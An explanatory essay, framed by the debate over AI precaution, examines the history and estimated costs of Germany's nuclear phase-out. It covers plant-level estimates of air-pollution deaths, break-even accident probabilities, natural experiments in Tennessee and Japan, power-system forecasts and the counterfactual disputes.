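# The costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out as an argument against AI precaution

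## What Germany decided in 2011

AI precaution means policies that restrict artificial intelligence before anyone has proved it dangerous. Its critics argue that Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors between 2011 and 2023 shows that too much caution can kill people and that temporary halts tend to last.

Germany sped up its phase-out, the closure of all its reactors, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its cooling systems failed. Within days the German government announced a three-month moratorium and took eight reactors off the grid, none of which ever ran again. Germany had already passed a law to end nuclear power in 2002, and had loosened it only in the autumn of 2010. How much harm the 2011 decision did depends partly on whether the 2002 law or the looser 2010 version would otherwise have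 applied.

### The first exit

Germany's first nuclear power stations date from the 1960s and its newest reactor from 1989. According to the broadcaster DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026), the country has had 37 reactors since 1961, which supplied up to 30% of its electricity.

In *Europe After Fukushima* (2012), by Kersten, Uekoetter and Vogt, the historian Frank Uekoetter describes how politicians of left and right agreed early on that West Germany needed nuclear reactors, partly to regain the scientific standing it had lost under the Nazis. The 1973 oil crisis strengthened that view. Opposition began in the 1970s with protests around the building sites. The village of Gorleben, which Lower Saxony had picked as a burial site for highly radioactive waste, became a symbol for hundreds of thousands of opponents, and the repository was never built. In 1986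 fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached much of the country.

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office under Gerhard Schröder in 1998. Over the next two years it banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of all existing ones by 2022, as the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) recount in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. The legislation followed in 2002, according to the industry association Foro Nuclear in *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026). Accounts therefore differ over whether the phase-out began in 2000 or 2002.

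In the autumn of 2010, despite vigorous protests, Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition, in office since 2009, extended the operating lives of the existing reactors and so moved the last closure into the 2030s. It kept the phase-out itself, so Germany was still planning to end nuclear power when the Fukushima accident happened.

### The moratorium and the two commissions

In early 2011, Germany's seventeen operating reactors produced about a quarter of its electricity. In the weeks after the Fukushima accident, an estimated 250,000 people across the country marched against nuclear power. Merkel suspended the reactors' lifetime extensions for three months, and eight of the older reactors went offline for testing: Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Krümmel, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1 and Unterweser.

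The government took advice from two bodies during the moratorium. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical experts, examined how well all seventeen reactors would withstand earthquakes, floods, power failures and aircraft crashes. In May 2011 it judged them better protected against flooding and loss of power than the Fukushima plant had been. It found some of the oldest reactors poorly protected against aircraft crashes but did not call for immediate closure.

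Merkel had also convened an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, with members from politics, universities, industry and the churches. At the end of May it advised that Germany could and should leave nuclear power within a decade, because there were less dangerous ways to make electricity. The argument for closing the reactors rested on a judgement about which risks a country should accept when it has alternatives. The engineers had found no defect that forced the government to close them.

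By then the government had decided to return to a version of the original plan, with 2022 as the end date. Parliament approved the law on 30 June 2011 with 513 of 600 votes. Most of the votes against came from the Left Party; 61 Greens voted in favour and six abstained. Uekoetter calls the law the first statement of nuclear policy in a generation to win support across the political spectrum.

The law took effect in August 2011, closing the eight idle reactors immediately and the other nine in stages. In the table, the capacities and the dates up to 2019 come from Jarvis and colleagues. The dates of the last six closures come from World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, somewhat less than the output of one large modern reactor.

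| Date of closure | Reactors | Capacity | Share of 2011 nuclear capacity closed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 8.4 GW | 41% |
| 2015 | 1 | 1.3 GW | 47% |
| 2017 | 1 | 1.3 GW | 54% |
| 2019 | 1 | 1.4 GW | 60% |
| December 2021 and April 2023 | 3 on each date | 8.1 GW | 100% |

The 8.4 GW that closed in 2011 made up about 5% of Germany's total generating capacity. That figure understates the loss, because reactors run day and night while wind turbines and solar panels depend on the weather. The seventeen reactors together had about 12% of the country's capacity and produced about 25% of its electricity.

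The last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, ran a few months past the deadline, until April 2023. Energy prices had surged after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the government granted a last-minute extension, as Brussels Signal (2026) reports.

### How much Fukushima changed

Uekoetter has no doubt that Merkel would have kept to a pro-nuclear course without the Fukushima accident, but he describes the accident as an accelerator and the 2011 vote as the last step in a decline of more than thirty years. He argues that protest alone might have achieved little. It succeeded because people inside the nuclear industry had also come to doubt the technology, until giving it up was the easiest option. The original plan was for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, to provide an almost endless supply of energy. Only a set of large conventional power stations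 remained of that plan.

Jarvis and colleagues instead attribute the closures to politics and a sudden rise in perceived risk, not to any change in the economics of German reactors. This matters for their method because, if the reactors had been about to close for commercial reasons, comparing the years before and after 2011 would count losses that were coming anyway as effects of the government's decision. Their account is compatible with Uekoetter's, which explains why few people were left to defend nuclear power when the shock came. The economists need only the narrower point that the existing reactors were still cheap to run in March 2011 and would have gone on running for some years.

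Germany's record is mixed evidence for the claim that temporary halts last. A three-month halt did become permanent for eight reactors, but Germany had already twice set an end date for nuclear power. The closures also became permanent only after parliament passed a separate law by a large majority, not because nobody lifted the moratorium. The earlier exit had been reversible too, as Merkel's coalition delayed it by about a decade in 2010 with an ordinary majority.

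### Support, then regret

The phase-out was still popular in 2015, when more than 81% of German residents favoured it in a survey cited by Jarvis and colleagues. The researchers estimate that the policy cost far more than it saved, and they suggest two reasons why people might support it anyway. One is that the average person greatly overestimates both the likelihood of a nuclear accident and the number of deaths it would cause, according to research on risk perception. The other is that illness from air pollution attracts less attention than a reactor accident on the news.

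Leaders of Merkel's own party, the Christian Democrats, later turned against the phase-out. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz told a chamber of commerce in Dessau that it had been "a serious strategic mistake to phase out nuclear energy". He said Germany did not have enough generating capacity and could not subsidise energy prices from the federal budget indefinitely. Foro Nuclear reported the remarks, as did *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout* in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Katherina Reiche, the economy and energy minister, then called the phase-out "a huge mistake" at a conference in Houston.

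On 10 March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission and a member of Merkel's cabinet in 2011, said Europe had made a strategic mistake in turning away from nuclear power. Chancellor Merz agreed and expressed regret, but added, "The decision is irreversible" (Bloomberg, *EU Made 'Mistake' in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says*, 2026). Neither proposed to undo Germany's phase-out. In April Merz said again that the decision had been wrong, and that correcting it would solve none of Germany's current supply problems (dpa, *Merz says nuclear power will not solve Germany's energy problems*, 2026).

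It is open to dispute whether the phase-out is literally "irreversible". The plants are at various stages of decommissioning, a physical obstacle that grows with time. According to DW, a return to nuclear power would also need a majority in parliament, which Merz could reach only with the votes of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and he has ruled out working with it. New plants also face a financial obstacle. Markus Krebber, who heads the electricity company RWE, said a private company could not justify investing in small modular reactors because no supplier would commit to a construction time and a fixed price.

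Others think the phase-out can still be reversed. Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree* (2026) reports that nuclear specialists and members of the chancellor's own party contradicted Merz. In November 2026 the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power, as Euronews reported in *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). A country can change its phase-out policy while its reactors still stand, as Belgium did. Jarvis and colleagues listed Belgium in 2019 among the countries planning to give up nuclear power entirely, but it has since decided to extend the lives of its reactors.

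The government is divided. Carsten Schneider, the environment minister, whose Social Democrats govern with Merz's party, told reporters that the phase-out had made Germany considerably safer and that nuclear power still depended on state support after three-quarters of a century. So the regret of 2026 is good evidence of what the chancellor thinks, but much weaker evidence about whether the phase-out did more harm than good. Merz and Reiche were speaking mainly about prices and supply during an energy crisis, and did not mention the deaths cited in the argument about AI.

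### Terms used in the dispute

The precautionary principle is the rule that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before the harm is proven. In its weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for putting off sensible protection. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, uses similar wording and refers to cost-effective measures, which leaves room to ask what a precaution costs. In the principle's strong form, an activity that might do serious harm should stop, or not start, until its promoters have shown it to be safe. This puts the burden of proof on the promoters, and it can leave out the harm that a replacement may do.

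Germany's conduct in 2011 fits neither form neatly. Taking eight reactors offline pending safety checks looks like the strong form. But the law that followed closed those eight permanently, which the Reactor Safety Commission had not asked for, and let nine others keep running, the last of them for almost twelve years. In his essay for Kersten and colleagues, the legal scholar Jens Kersten, who considers the phase-out reasonable and constitutional, finds it odd that German politicians treated the risk as too great to bear and yet acceptable for another ten years.

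The phase-out's effect on electricity prices is the difference between actual prices and the counterfactual, meaning what prices would have been without the phase-out. The average German wholesale price fell from $70.70 per megawatt-hour in 2010 to $41.80 in 2017, in constant dollars. Jarvis and colleagues nonetheless find that the phase-out raised prices, because without it they would have fallen further. Much else changed in those years, including renewable capacity, which more than doubled from 52.1 to 112.5 GW, and the price of coal, which fell.

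The phase-out has at least two plausible counterfactuals. If the 2010 extension would otherwise have survived, the 2011 decision removed the output of the eight reactors and, later, that of the newer ones, in some cases into the 2030s. If a later government would have returned to the 2000 exit anyway, all the reactors would have closed by 2022 and the decision only brought some closures forward. In that case it removed at most 8.4 GW for nearly twelve years, plus smaller amounts from the reactors that closed between 2015 and 2021, and probably less, since the oldest reactors would have closed first. A study that compares the real Germany with one that had no phase-out measures a larger effect than that of bringing closures forward.

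An external cost falls on people other than the producer and the buyer. A household that heats with a wood stove pays for the wood, but the neighbours breathe some of the smoke. Coal power has large external costs, in illness, early death and damage to the climate. Nuclear power also has external costs, in the risk of an accident and in waste that later generations must guard.

To add deaths to a sum in euros or dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small cuts in risk. Suppose car buyers will each pay €300 for a safety feature that lowers their chance of dying in a crash by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 buyers, the feature prevents one death on average, and together they pay €3 million, which is the value of a statistical life for this group. This value does not put a price on any particular person, and it varies with the income of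 the people studied and the kind of risk. The choice of value matters a good deal in the German case because deaths from air pollution account for most of the cost that Jarvis and colleagues attribute to the phase-out.

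## The plant-level estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha

The figure of 1,100 deaths a year comes from the working paper that Jarvis and colleagues released in December 2019. The revised version, published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022, gives a lower cost, €3 to €8 billion a year. In both versions, the economists compared, plant by plant, Germany as it was with a Germany in which the closed reactors had kept running.

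### From closed reactors to deaths

The harm from coal smoke depends on which plant burns the coal, because two plants with the same fuel can emit very different amounts of pollution per unit of electricity, and one may be near a large city. But hourly output data for individual German plants are available only from 2015, four years after the first closures, so the economists could not look up which plants had made up for the lost nuclear power.

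Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha could make a rougher comparison by fuel type for the twelve months before and after the March 2011 closures. At a given level of demand, nuclear output fell by about 5 GW, while hard coal rose by 2 to 3 GW and gas by about 2 GW. This comparison is unreliable over longer periods. Between 2011 and 2015, coal became much cheaper and gas more expensive, so coal plants would have displaced some gas generation even if every reactor had kept running.

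The economists therefore used a random forest for the years up to 2017. This is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plant burns gas or whether demand is high. Its prediction for a new case is the average of the group that case falls into. There were about 4.5 million cases, each covering one plant in one hour between 2015 and 2017, and the forest predicted the share of its capacity that the plant was using. The inputs included the plant's fuel and location, the weather, the plant's running costs relative to its rivals', and the demand left over after wind, solar and nuclear power. The economists treated each border crossing as another plant, with imports as its output.

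The economists then used the trained model to predict every plant's output for each hour from 2010 to 2017, once under actual conditions and once under a counterfactual without the phase-out. For the counterfactual, they assumed that the ten reactors that shut between 2011 and 2017 would have run at 80% of capacity on average, and they subtracted that electricity from what the remaining plants had to supply. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

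This works because an extra 6 GW of nuclear power affects a coal plant in much the same way as an extra 6 GW of wind power, and the training years had plenty of windy and windless hours. The method needed one correction because, in the model's middle predictions, other sources replaced only about 40 of the roughly 50 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) that the reactors would have produced each year. Supply has to equal demand, so the economists used slightly higher predictions to close the gap.

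Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used each plant's extra output to calculate how much extra fuel it burned, and then how much more carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles it emitted. They based the health effects on *Last Gasp* (2018), in which Jones and colleagues estimated the damage from about 400 of Europe's largest coal plants. Only about a tenth of the plants in the German model were among those 400, so for the rest the economists used the damage figures of the nearest plant that had them. They valued each death at $7.9 million and each tonne of carbon dioxide at $50.

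### How accurate the predictions are

The usual score for such a model is R², the share of the variation in the data that its predictions account for. The random forest scored 0.61 for single hours and 0.93 for yearly averages, against 0.37 and 0.63 for an ordinary linear regression with the same inputs. The yearly score matters more because the results are yearly totals. Jarvis and colleagues warn against relying on the prediction for a single plant in a single hour.

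These scores may overstate the model's accuracy. The economists split the data from 2015 to 2017 at random into fifths, trained the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. A plant's output at three in the afternoon could be in the training data and its output at four o'clock in the test. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, show that such random splits exaggerate accuracy when the data cover the same units over time. They mention the published paper only as an example of machine learning in policy research and did not re-examine it. But the problem matters here because the model also had to predict the years 2011 to 2014, for which no hourly plant data exist. Training the model on two of the three years and predicting the third would have been a harder test.

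The economists checked the earlier years indirectly, using air pollution monitors near the plants. For four of the five pollutants they tried, predicted output from 2010 to 2017 rose and fell with pollution at the monitors in much the same way as actual output did from 2015 onward. The fifth, sulphur dioxide, showed no clear link with either actual or predicted output.

The working paper's model seems to overestimate generation from coal and underestimate it from gas, which gives some reason to doubt its results. In the scenario with the phase-out, plants burning lignite (brown coal) produce an average of 160 TWh a year and gas plants 40 TWh. Actual lignite output was 131 TWh in 2010 and 138 TWh in 2017, and actual gas output was 54 and 72 TWh. The comparison is only suggestive, because an average over several years need not match two single years. If the bias is the same in both scenarios,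 most of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

The estimates also have no standard errors, the usual measure of how far chance could have moved a result, so the count of 1,142 deaths looks more exact than it is. The economists say that nobody has been able to derive standard errors for machine-learning predictions without a randomised experiment.

### The working paper's figures

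The table shows the average yearly change that Jarvis and colleagues attribute to the phase-out between March 2011 and the end of 2017.

| Source of electricity | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 (million tonnes) | Deaths from air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 | – | – |
| Hard coal | +28.5 | +25.8 | +905 |
| Lignite | +6.1 | +6.9 | +155 |
| Gas | +8.3 | +3.3 | +73 |
| Oil | +0.4 | +0.3 | +9 |
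| Net imports | +10.2 | not counted | not counted |
| Total | about 0 | +36.3 | +1,142 |

Hard coal replaced about half of the lost electricity and caused four-fifths of the deaths. Germany remained a net exporter, but its net exports were 17.2 TWh a year instead of the 27.4 TWh expected without the phase-out. The estimate omits pollution from any extra coal and gas that neighbouring countries burned as a result, so it is too low in that respect.

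The total cost comes to $12.2 billion a year. Deaths make up $8.7 billion of it, climate damage $1.8 billion, the higher running costs of fossil plants and imports $1.6 billion, and non-fatal illness $0.2 billion. Against this the economists set a saving of $0.2 billion from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. (The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The largest item, $8.7 billion, is 1,100 deaths multiplied by $7.9 million per death. The unrounded count of 1,142 deaths would give $9.0 billion, so the working paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. The value per life affects the result far more than this rounding. The economists also tried $3 million, an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and one of the lowest they had seen for Germany, which cuts the cost of the deaths to $3.3 billion. They put the new total at $6.4 billion,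 although replacing $8.7 billion with $3.3 billion in their own sum gives $6.8 billion. If the deaths were given no money value, about $3.5 billion a year would remain.

The number of deaths is less certain than the price. As a check, the economists also estimated deaths using readings from the three pollution monitors nearest each plant. They measured how much pollution rose on days when the plant produced more, then applied results from European health studies to the people living within 20 km. This gave 493 deaths a year, less than half the main method's estimate. The working paper gives the cost of these deaths as $4.3 billion in its text and $4.7 billion in its tables.

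The economists call the two results remarkably consistent, which overstates their agreement. They prefer the higher one because it covers more pollutants and allows for pollution that travels. The monitor result is probably too low, because its 20 km limit takes in only about 7.5% of Germany's population. But the monitor method is also biased upward. On still winter days, fossil plants run harder because there is little wind power, and smoke from traffic and heating lingers, so some of the pollution measured near the plants will have come from those other sources. A fair reading of the working paper is that the phase-out caused several hundred to somewhat over a thousand deaths a year.

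Other assumptions affect the total less. The phase-out may have led Germany to build wind and solar power faster, and if it added 30 TWh of renewable electricity a year by the end of the decade, the cost falls from $12.2 to $10.4 billion. Valuing nuclear waste and accident risk at ten times the usual estimate raises the yearly benefit of the closures from $0.2 to $2 billion. Keeping the reactors open would have required about $10 billion of investment, but closing them required new fossil plants costing $8 to $28 billion. These one-off sums are small compared with two decades of yearly costs.

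The phase-out also raised wholesale electricity prices by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or 3.9%. Nuclear plants lost $1.6 billion a year in operating profit, while lignite and hard coal plants gained about $0.7 billion. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil plants, and the economists suggest that this softened the companies' opposition to the phase-out.

### The published paper

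The published paper uses data up to 2019, two years more than the working paper. In *Out of phase*, a short article on the results, Deschenes (2022) writes that coal and net imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after accounting for faster investment in renewables, and that the effects lasted through 2019. The main change is in the cost, which Jarvis and colleagues now put at €3 to €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths caused by air pollution. The working paper's $12.2 billion was about €10.8 billion at the average exchange rate for 2017, so the top of the new range is about a quarter lower and the bottom more than two-thirds lower.

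The figures of 1,100 deaths a year and $12.2 billion both come from the working paper. The €3 to €8 billion range comes from a different version of the study, so citing it alongside the 1,100 deaths mixes the two versions.

The higher figures are the ones that spread. The Washington Examiner ran the headline *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, and the news site Grist reported that keeping the reactors open would have saved 1,100 lives a year. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted both the $12 billion and the 1,100 deaths and concluded that the closures had "killed thousands of people". That is a correct reading of the working paper, since 1,100 deaths a year from 2011 to 2017 add up to more than 7,000. All three pieces appeared before the economists revised the paper, so a writer who repeats their numbers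 today is quoting a first version that has been replaced.

### How likely an accident would have to be

A precaution can be worth its cost even if the disaster never happens. Jarvis and colleagues therefore calculated a break-even probability, the chance of disaster that the phase-out must remove for its expected benefit to equal its cost:

break-even probability = yearly cost × number of years ÷ cost of the disaster

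Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha assumed that without the 2011 decision the reactors would have closed in the same order but ten years later, the last in 2032. The phase-out therefore reduced nuclear output for 21 years from 2011. At $12 billion a year, that costs about $250 billion. They took the cost of a disaster to be about $750 billion, the highest estimate of what the Fukushima accident will cost Japan. On these figures, the benefits of the closures cover their costs only if the German reactors would otherwise have had at least a 33% chance (250 ÷ 750) of an accident on the scale of Fukushima. With the lowest estimate of Fukushima's cost, $330 billion, the chance would have to be about 76%.

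In the published paper, the phase-out costs €3 to €8 billion a year, or €63 to €168 billion over 21 years. Fukushima cost $750 billion, or about €660 billion, so the break-even probability of an accident on that scale falls to between 9.5% and 25%.

Both versions of the sum treat the yearly cost as constant, which is a rough assumption. More reactors closed after 2017, which raises the cost, but losing a unit of nuclear power does less harm as wind and solar replace coal.

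Jarvis and colleagues relied on a statistical study of past accidents for the chance of a new one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) uses 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 to estimate how often large losses occur. Nuclear engineers usually add up the probabilities of each failure they can foresee instead, but several statistical studies have found that this method greatly underestimates how often accidents happen. The 2015 version of the paper puts the chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's, somewhere in the world, at 50% within 50 years. The 2017 version, which Jarvis and colleagues cite, puts it at 50% within 60 to 150 years.

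Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors in 2011. If its reactors were as risky as the average reactor, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was between 0.4% and 1%, or about 1.2% with the 2015 estimate. Jarvis and colleagues think German reactors were almost certainly safer than average.

To justify costs of $12 billion a year, the closures would have to remove a 1.6% yearly chance of a $750 billion accident. The 2017 estimate for all the world's reactors combined is 0.5% to 1.2% a year. At the published paper's costs, Germany's reactors would still have to be about as dangerous as the whole world's fleet.

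This argument's weak point is the size of the worst possible accident. Wheatley and colleagues found that losses from nuclear accidents since 1980 follow a distribution with a very heavy tail, in which one event can cause more damage than all the others combined. Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60% of the damage in their records. If accident damage has no upper limit, the expected loss in their model is infinite, and comparing averages cannot settle the question. They mention that a worst-case accident at a reactor near New York or Zurich could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

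An accident costing $10 trillion would lower the break-even probability to 2.5% with the working paper's costs, and to about 0.7% with the bottom of the published range. But such an accident is also less likely than another Fukushima. If the tail estimated by Wheatley and colleagues extends that far, the chance of one in Germany over 21 years would be about 0.2% to 0.4%. That is still below the break-even probability, though only by a factor of two or three at the low end of the cost range, and Wheatley and colleagues attach "tremendous estimation uncertainty" to their forecasts. A defender of the phase-out on grounds of accident risk has to argue from disasters far worse than Fukushima.

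### Risk aversion and invisible deaths

Someone who dislikes risk may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure a house. Jarvis and colleagues accept that this could in principle justify closing the reactors. But a 1% chance of losing $750 billion is an expected loss of $7.5 billion, and Germany paid $250 billion to avoid it by the working paper's estimate, 33 times the expected loss. Using the lowest published cost, it still paid about nine times the expected loss. The economists conclude that risk aversion alone could explain the decision only if it were extreme.

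They find it more plausible that air pollution attracts less attention than accidents because its victims are hard to trace. Coal smoke slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people, who also breathe fumes from cars and factories, so no doctor can say which patients a particular power plant killed. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) makes the same point about transport. Road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, far more than plane and train crashes, but people react more emotionally to the crashes.

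Deschenes adds that many Germans remember the fear after Chernobyl, and that the benefits of the phase-out are hard to measure, so its popularity may partly reflect a lack of information. Politicians and commentators had also overlooked air pollution. Jarvis told Grist that the debate had been mostly about electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best".

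## Other studies and the case for the phase-out

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used a machine-learning model of one electricity market. Other researchers have estimated the costs with simpler arithmetic, studied reactor closures in other countries, or forecast the effects with models of the power system. Defenders of the phase-out have raised objections that apply to all of these studies.

### Adding up the lost electricity

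In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) put the death toll much higher, at about 24,600 between 2011 and March 2026. They wrote it for WePlanet, a network of environmental groups that campaigns for nuclear power, and for the Anthropocene Institute, which promotes clean-energy technology and helps fund WePlanet.

Their method is simple multiplication. German reactors produced 132.9 TWh in 2010. The researchers counted each later year's shortfall from that figure as lost output, 1,086 TWh in all. They assumed that coal replaced 98% of the loss and gas 2% until 2023, with a larger share of gas since then. They counted 24.5 deaths per TWh from coal and 2.8 per TWh from gas, using rates from a 2007 article in *The Lancet*. A similar calculation gave them 950 million tonnes of extra CO2.

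Their total is about three times what the working paper by Jarvis and colleagues implies for the years up to 2017. Yet for those same years the two methods nearly agree on deaths:

| Average for 2011–2017 | Jarvis and colleagues | Núñez-Mujica and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output lost per year | 53 TWh | 44 TWh |
| Share of the loss replaced by coal | 65% | 98% |
| Deaths per year | 1,142 | about 1,070 |
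| CO2 per TWh lost (million tonnes) | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The two estimates agree partly by luck, because some of their differences offset each other. Compared with the estimate that uses a 2010 baseline, Jarvis and colleagues attribute less of the replacement power to coal but more deaths to each unit of hard coal. They also assume that more nuclear power was lost, because they count Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, two of the eight reactors that closed in 2011. The 2010 baseline leaves these out because they had stood idle since 2007 and 2009, respectively. If they would have stayed idle anyway, the plant-level estimate by Jarvis and colleagues is somewhat too high.

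About 70% of the 24,600 deaths fall after 2017, and this part of the estimate is weaker. It assumes every reactor running in 2010 would still have been producing as much in 2026. About 8,400 of the deaths fall in 2023 or later, by which time the 2002 law would have closed all or nearly all the reactors. Even Jarvis and colleagues, in their break-even calculation, assumed the eight oldest would have closed in 2021. The estimate also uses the same death rate for coal in 2025 as in 2011, which ignores any improvement in filters.

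Núñez-Mujica and colleagues also put the cost of the extra CO2 at €74 billion, or about €1,800 per household. They priced every tonne since 2011 at €78, the price of an EU emission permit in September 2025. Permits cost far less for most of the 2010s, so consumers cannot have paid nearly that much.

Two of the same researchers had earlier estimated a far lower total of 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of CO2, in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025). They used hourly data that begin in 2015. If we count only the nuclear output lost since 2015, the later report's yearly figures give about 234 TWh and 5,600 deaths, so the earlier total probably leaves out the eight reactors that closed in 2011. The later report takes its 98% share for coal from the same hourly analysis, so neither estimate independently confirms the other.

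### Closures in Tennessee and Japan

In a natural experiment, researchers use an event outside their control that affects some places more than others. One such event came in 1985, when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company in the American South, shut down all five of its working reactors, at Browns Ferry in March and Sequoyah in August. Regulators had stepped up their inspections after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

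Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, compared the eighteen months before the shutdown with the eighteen months after. Coal plants replaced the lost power one for one, because a drought was limiting hydropower. Severnini grouped the counties with coal plants by how much their plants' output rose, and used those where output barely changed as a control group.

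In the most affected counties, airborne particles rose above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, still under the American legal limit of 75 at the time, and newborns weighed about 134 grams less. Severnini found no statistically significant effect where the concentration stayed below 50. The largest increase was at the Paradise plant in Kentucky, where output rose by about 27%, replacing a quarter of the missing nuclear power, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*.

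Severnini's study is good evidence that closing reactors can harm health through coal smoke, because the unaffected counties show what would have happened without the closures. Jarvis and colleagues had no such control group and had to predict this. But Severnini measured birth weight, not deaths, and the effect appears only around the plants that increased their output most.

The TVA also had better reasons to stop its reactors than Germany did. Inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and an outside review concluded that operators could not safely shut down the Sequoyah reactors in an accident. The closures were temporary, with Sequoyah out of service until November 1988 and Browns Ferry for about five years.

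In Japan the harm came from higher electricity prices. After the Fukushima accident, all the country's nuclear plants stopped operating and power companies switched to more expensive fossil fuels. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They treat the price rise as a natural experiment because the accident, not a change in demand, caused it. They estimate that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

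That comparison leaves out any later accident that the shutdown may have prevented, so it doesn't show whether Japan was right to stop its reactors. The result also doesn't carry over easily to Germany. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the phase-out raised German wholesale prices by 3.9%, and they note that the wholesale price makes up only about a quarter of what households and small businesses pay. Household bills would therefore rise by about 1%, which is probably too little to cause many deaths from cold.

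### Forecasts from power-system models

Economists writing soon after the 2011 decision had little data on its effects, so they used power-system models to simulate how power plants would compete to meet demand with and without the early closures.

*German Nuclear Phase-out Policy* (Traber and Kemfert, 2012) forecast that the faster phase-out would raise German wholesale electricity prices by 4% to 12% by 2020. It also forecast that the price of an EU emission permit would rise by €1.80 to €3 per tonne of CO2. Claudia Kemfert, an energy economist at the research institute DIW Berlin, is one of the best-known defenders of the phase-out. In early 2012 she led a project on the same questions for Greenpeace, according to DIW Berlin's *Die Auswirkungen des Atomausstiegs in Deutschland auf Strompreise und Klimaschutz*.

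Knopf, Pahle and colleagues, in *Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2014), compared closing the last reactor in 2022 with closing it in 2038. In their model, the earlier date raised wholesale prices by 11% in 2015 and 23% in 2020, and added 45 to 70 million tonnes of CO2 a year between 2015 and 2030. They found that fuel and permit prices affected electricity prices much more than the phase-out did. They assumed that Germany would import electricity only at a very high price, and that an emission permit would cost €26 in 2015. By the time they published, permits had become cheaper and renewables had grown faster than expected.

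Kunz and Weigt, in *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out* (2014), checked the early forecasts against what happened from 2011 to 2013. As the modellers had predicted, fossil plants produced more at first and Germany exported less. The effect on imports lasted only a few months. From 2012 the growth of renewables, including about 7 GW of new solar capacity a year, outweighed the closures, and exports rose. Kunz and Weigt call the overall impact modest.

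### Coal, renewables and the counterfactual

Defenders of the phase-out can correctly say that Germany did not burn more coal than before. Total output from coal plants was about the same in 2017 as in 2010, since a small fall in hard coal offset a small rise in lignite. In the published debate *Do we need nuclear power for a successful energy transition?* (Rubner and Kemfert, 2024), Kemfert argues that renewables have more than made up for the lost nuclear power. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues agree that, by volume, mainly renewables filled the gap.

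But the estimated effect of the phase-out depends on what it is compared with. If a country closes reactors that produced 50 TWh a year and builds wind farms that produce the same amount, it burns as much coal as before. If it had built the wind farms and kept the reactors, it could have generated 50 TWh less from coal each year. This also applies to the modest impact that Kunz and Weigt found, because they mostly compared one year with another.

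This reply assumes that Germany would have built the wind farms anyway, and some defenders of the phase-out dispute this. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power* (2026) credits the phase-out with opening the way for renewables, which now cover well over half of Germany's electricity needs. The foundation is close to the Green Party. Kemfert adds that reactors are too inflexible to work well alongside wind and solar power.

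The economists tested this idea in the working paper using a change in official targets. Germany had planned to get at least 30% of its electricity from renewables by 2020, and raised the target to 35% after the 2011 decision, a difference of about 30 TWh a year. The economists attributed all of the increase to the phase-out and assumed it built up gradually, which lowered fossil generation by about 5 TWh a year on average. This reduced the estimated yearly cost from $12.2 to $10.4 billion. Air pollution accounted for $1.1 billion of the saving, climate damage for $0.5 billion and running costs for $0.2 billion.

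They regard this as an upper bound. Wind and solar producers received a guaranteed price, so the rise in wholesale prices gave them little extra reason to build. Still, a change in a target is a rough measure of a political effect, and the test covers only the years to 2017. The phase-out would have had to bring forward about 50 TWh of renewable power a year, almost from the start, to cancel most of the cost in those years. None of these studies offers evidence of an effect that large.

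### The European emissions cap

Power companies in the EU need a permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the EU limits the number of permits. If German plants emit more, permits become more expensive and companies elsewhere emit less. Knopf and colleagues conclude that the phase-out has no effect on the EU's total emissions. They add that Germany's first nuclear exit was already law when the system began in 2005.

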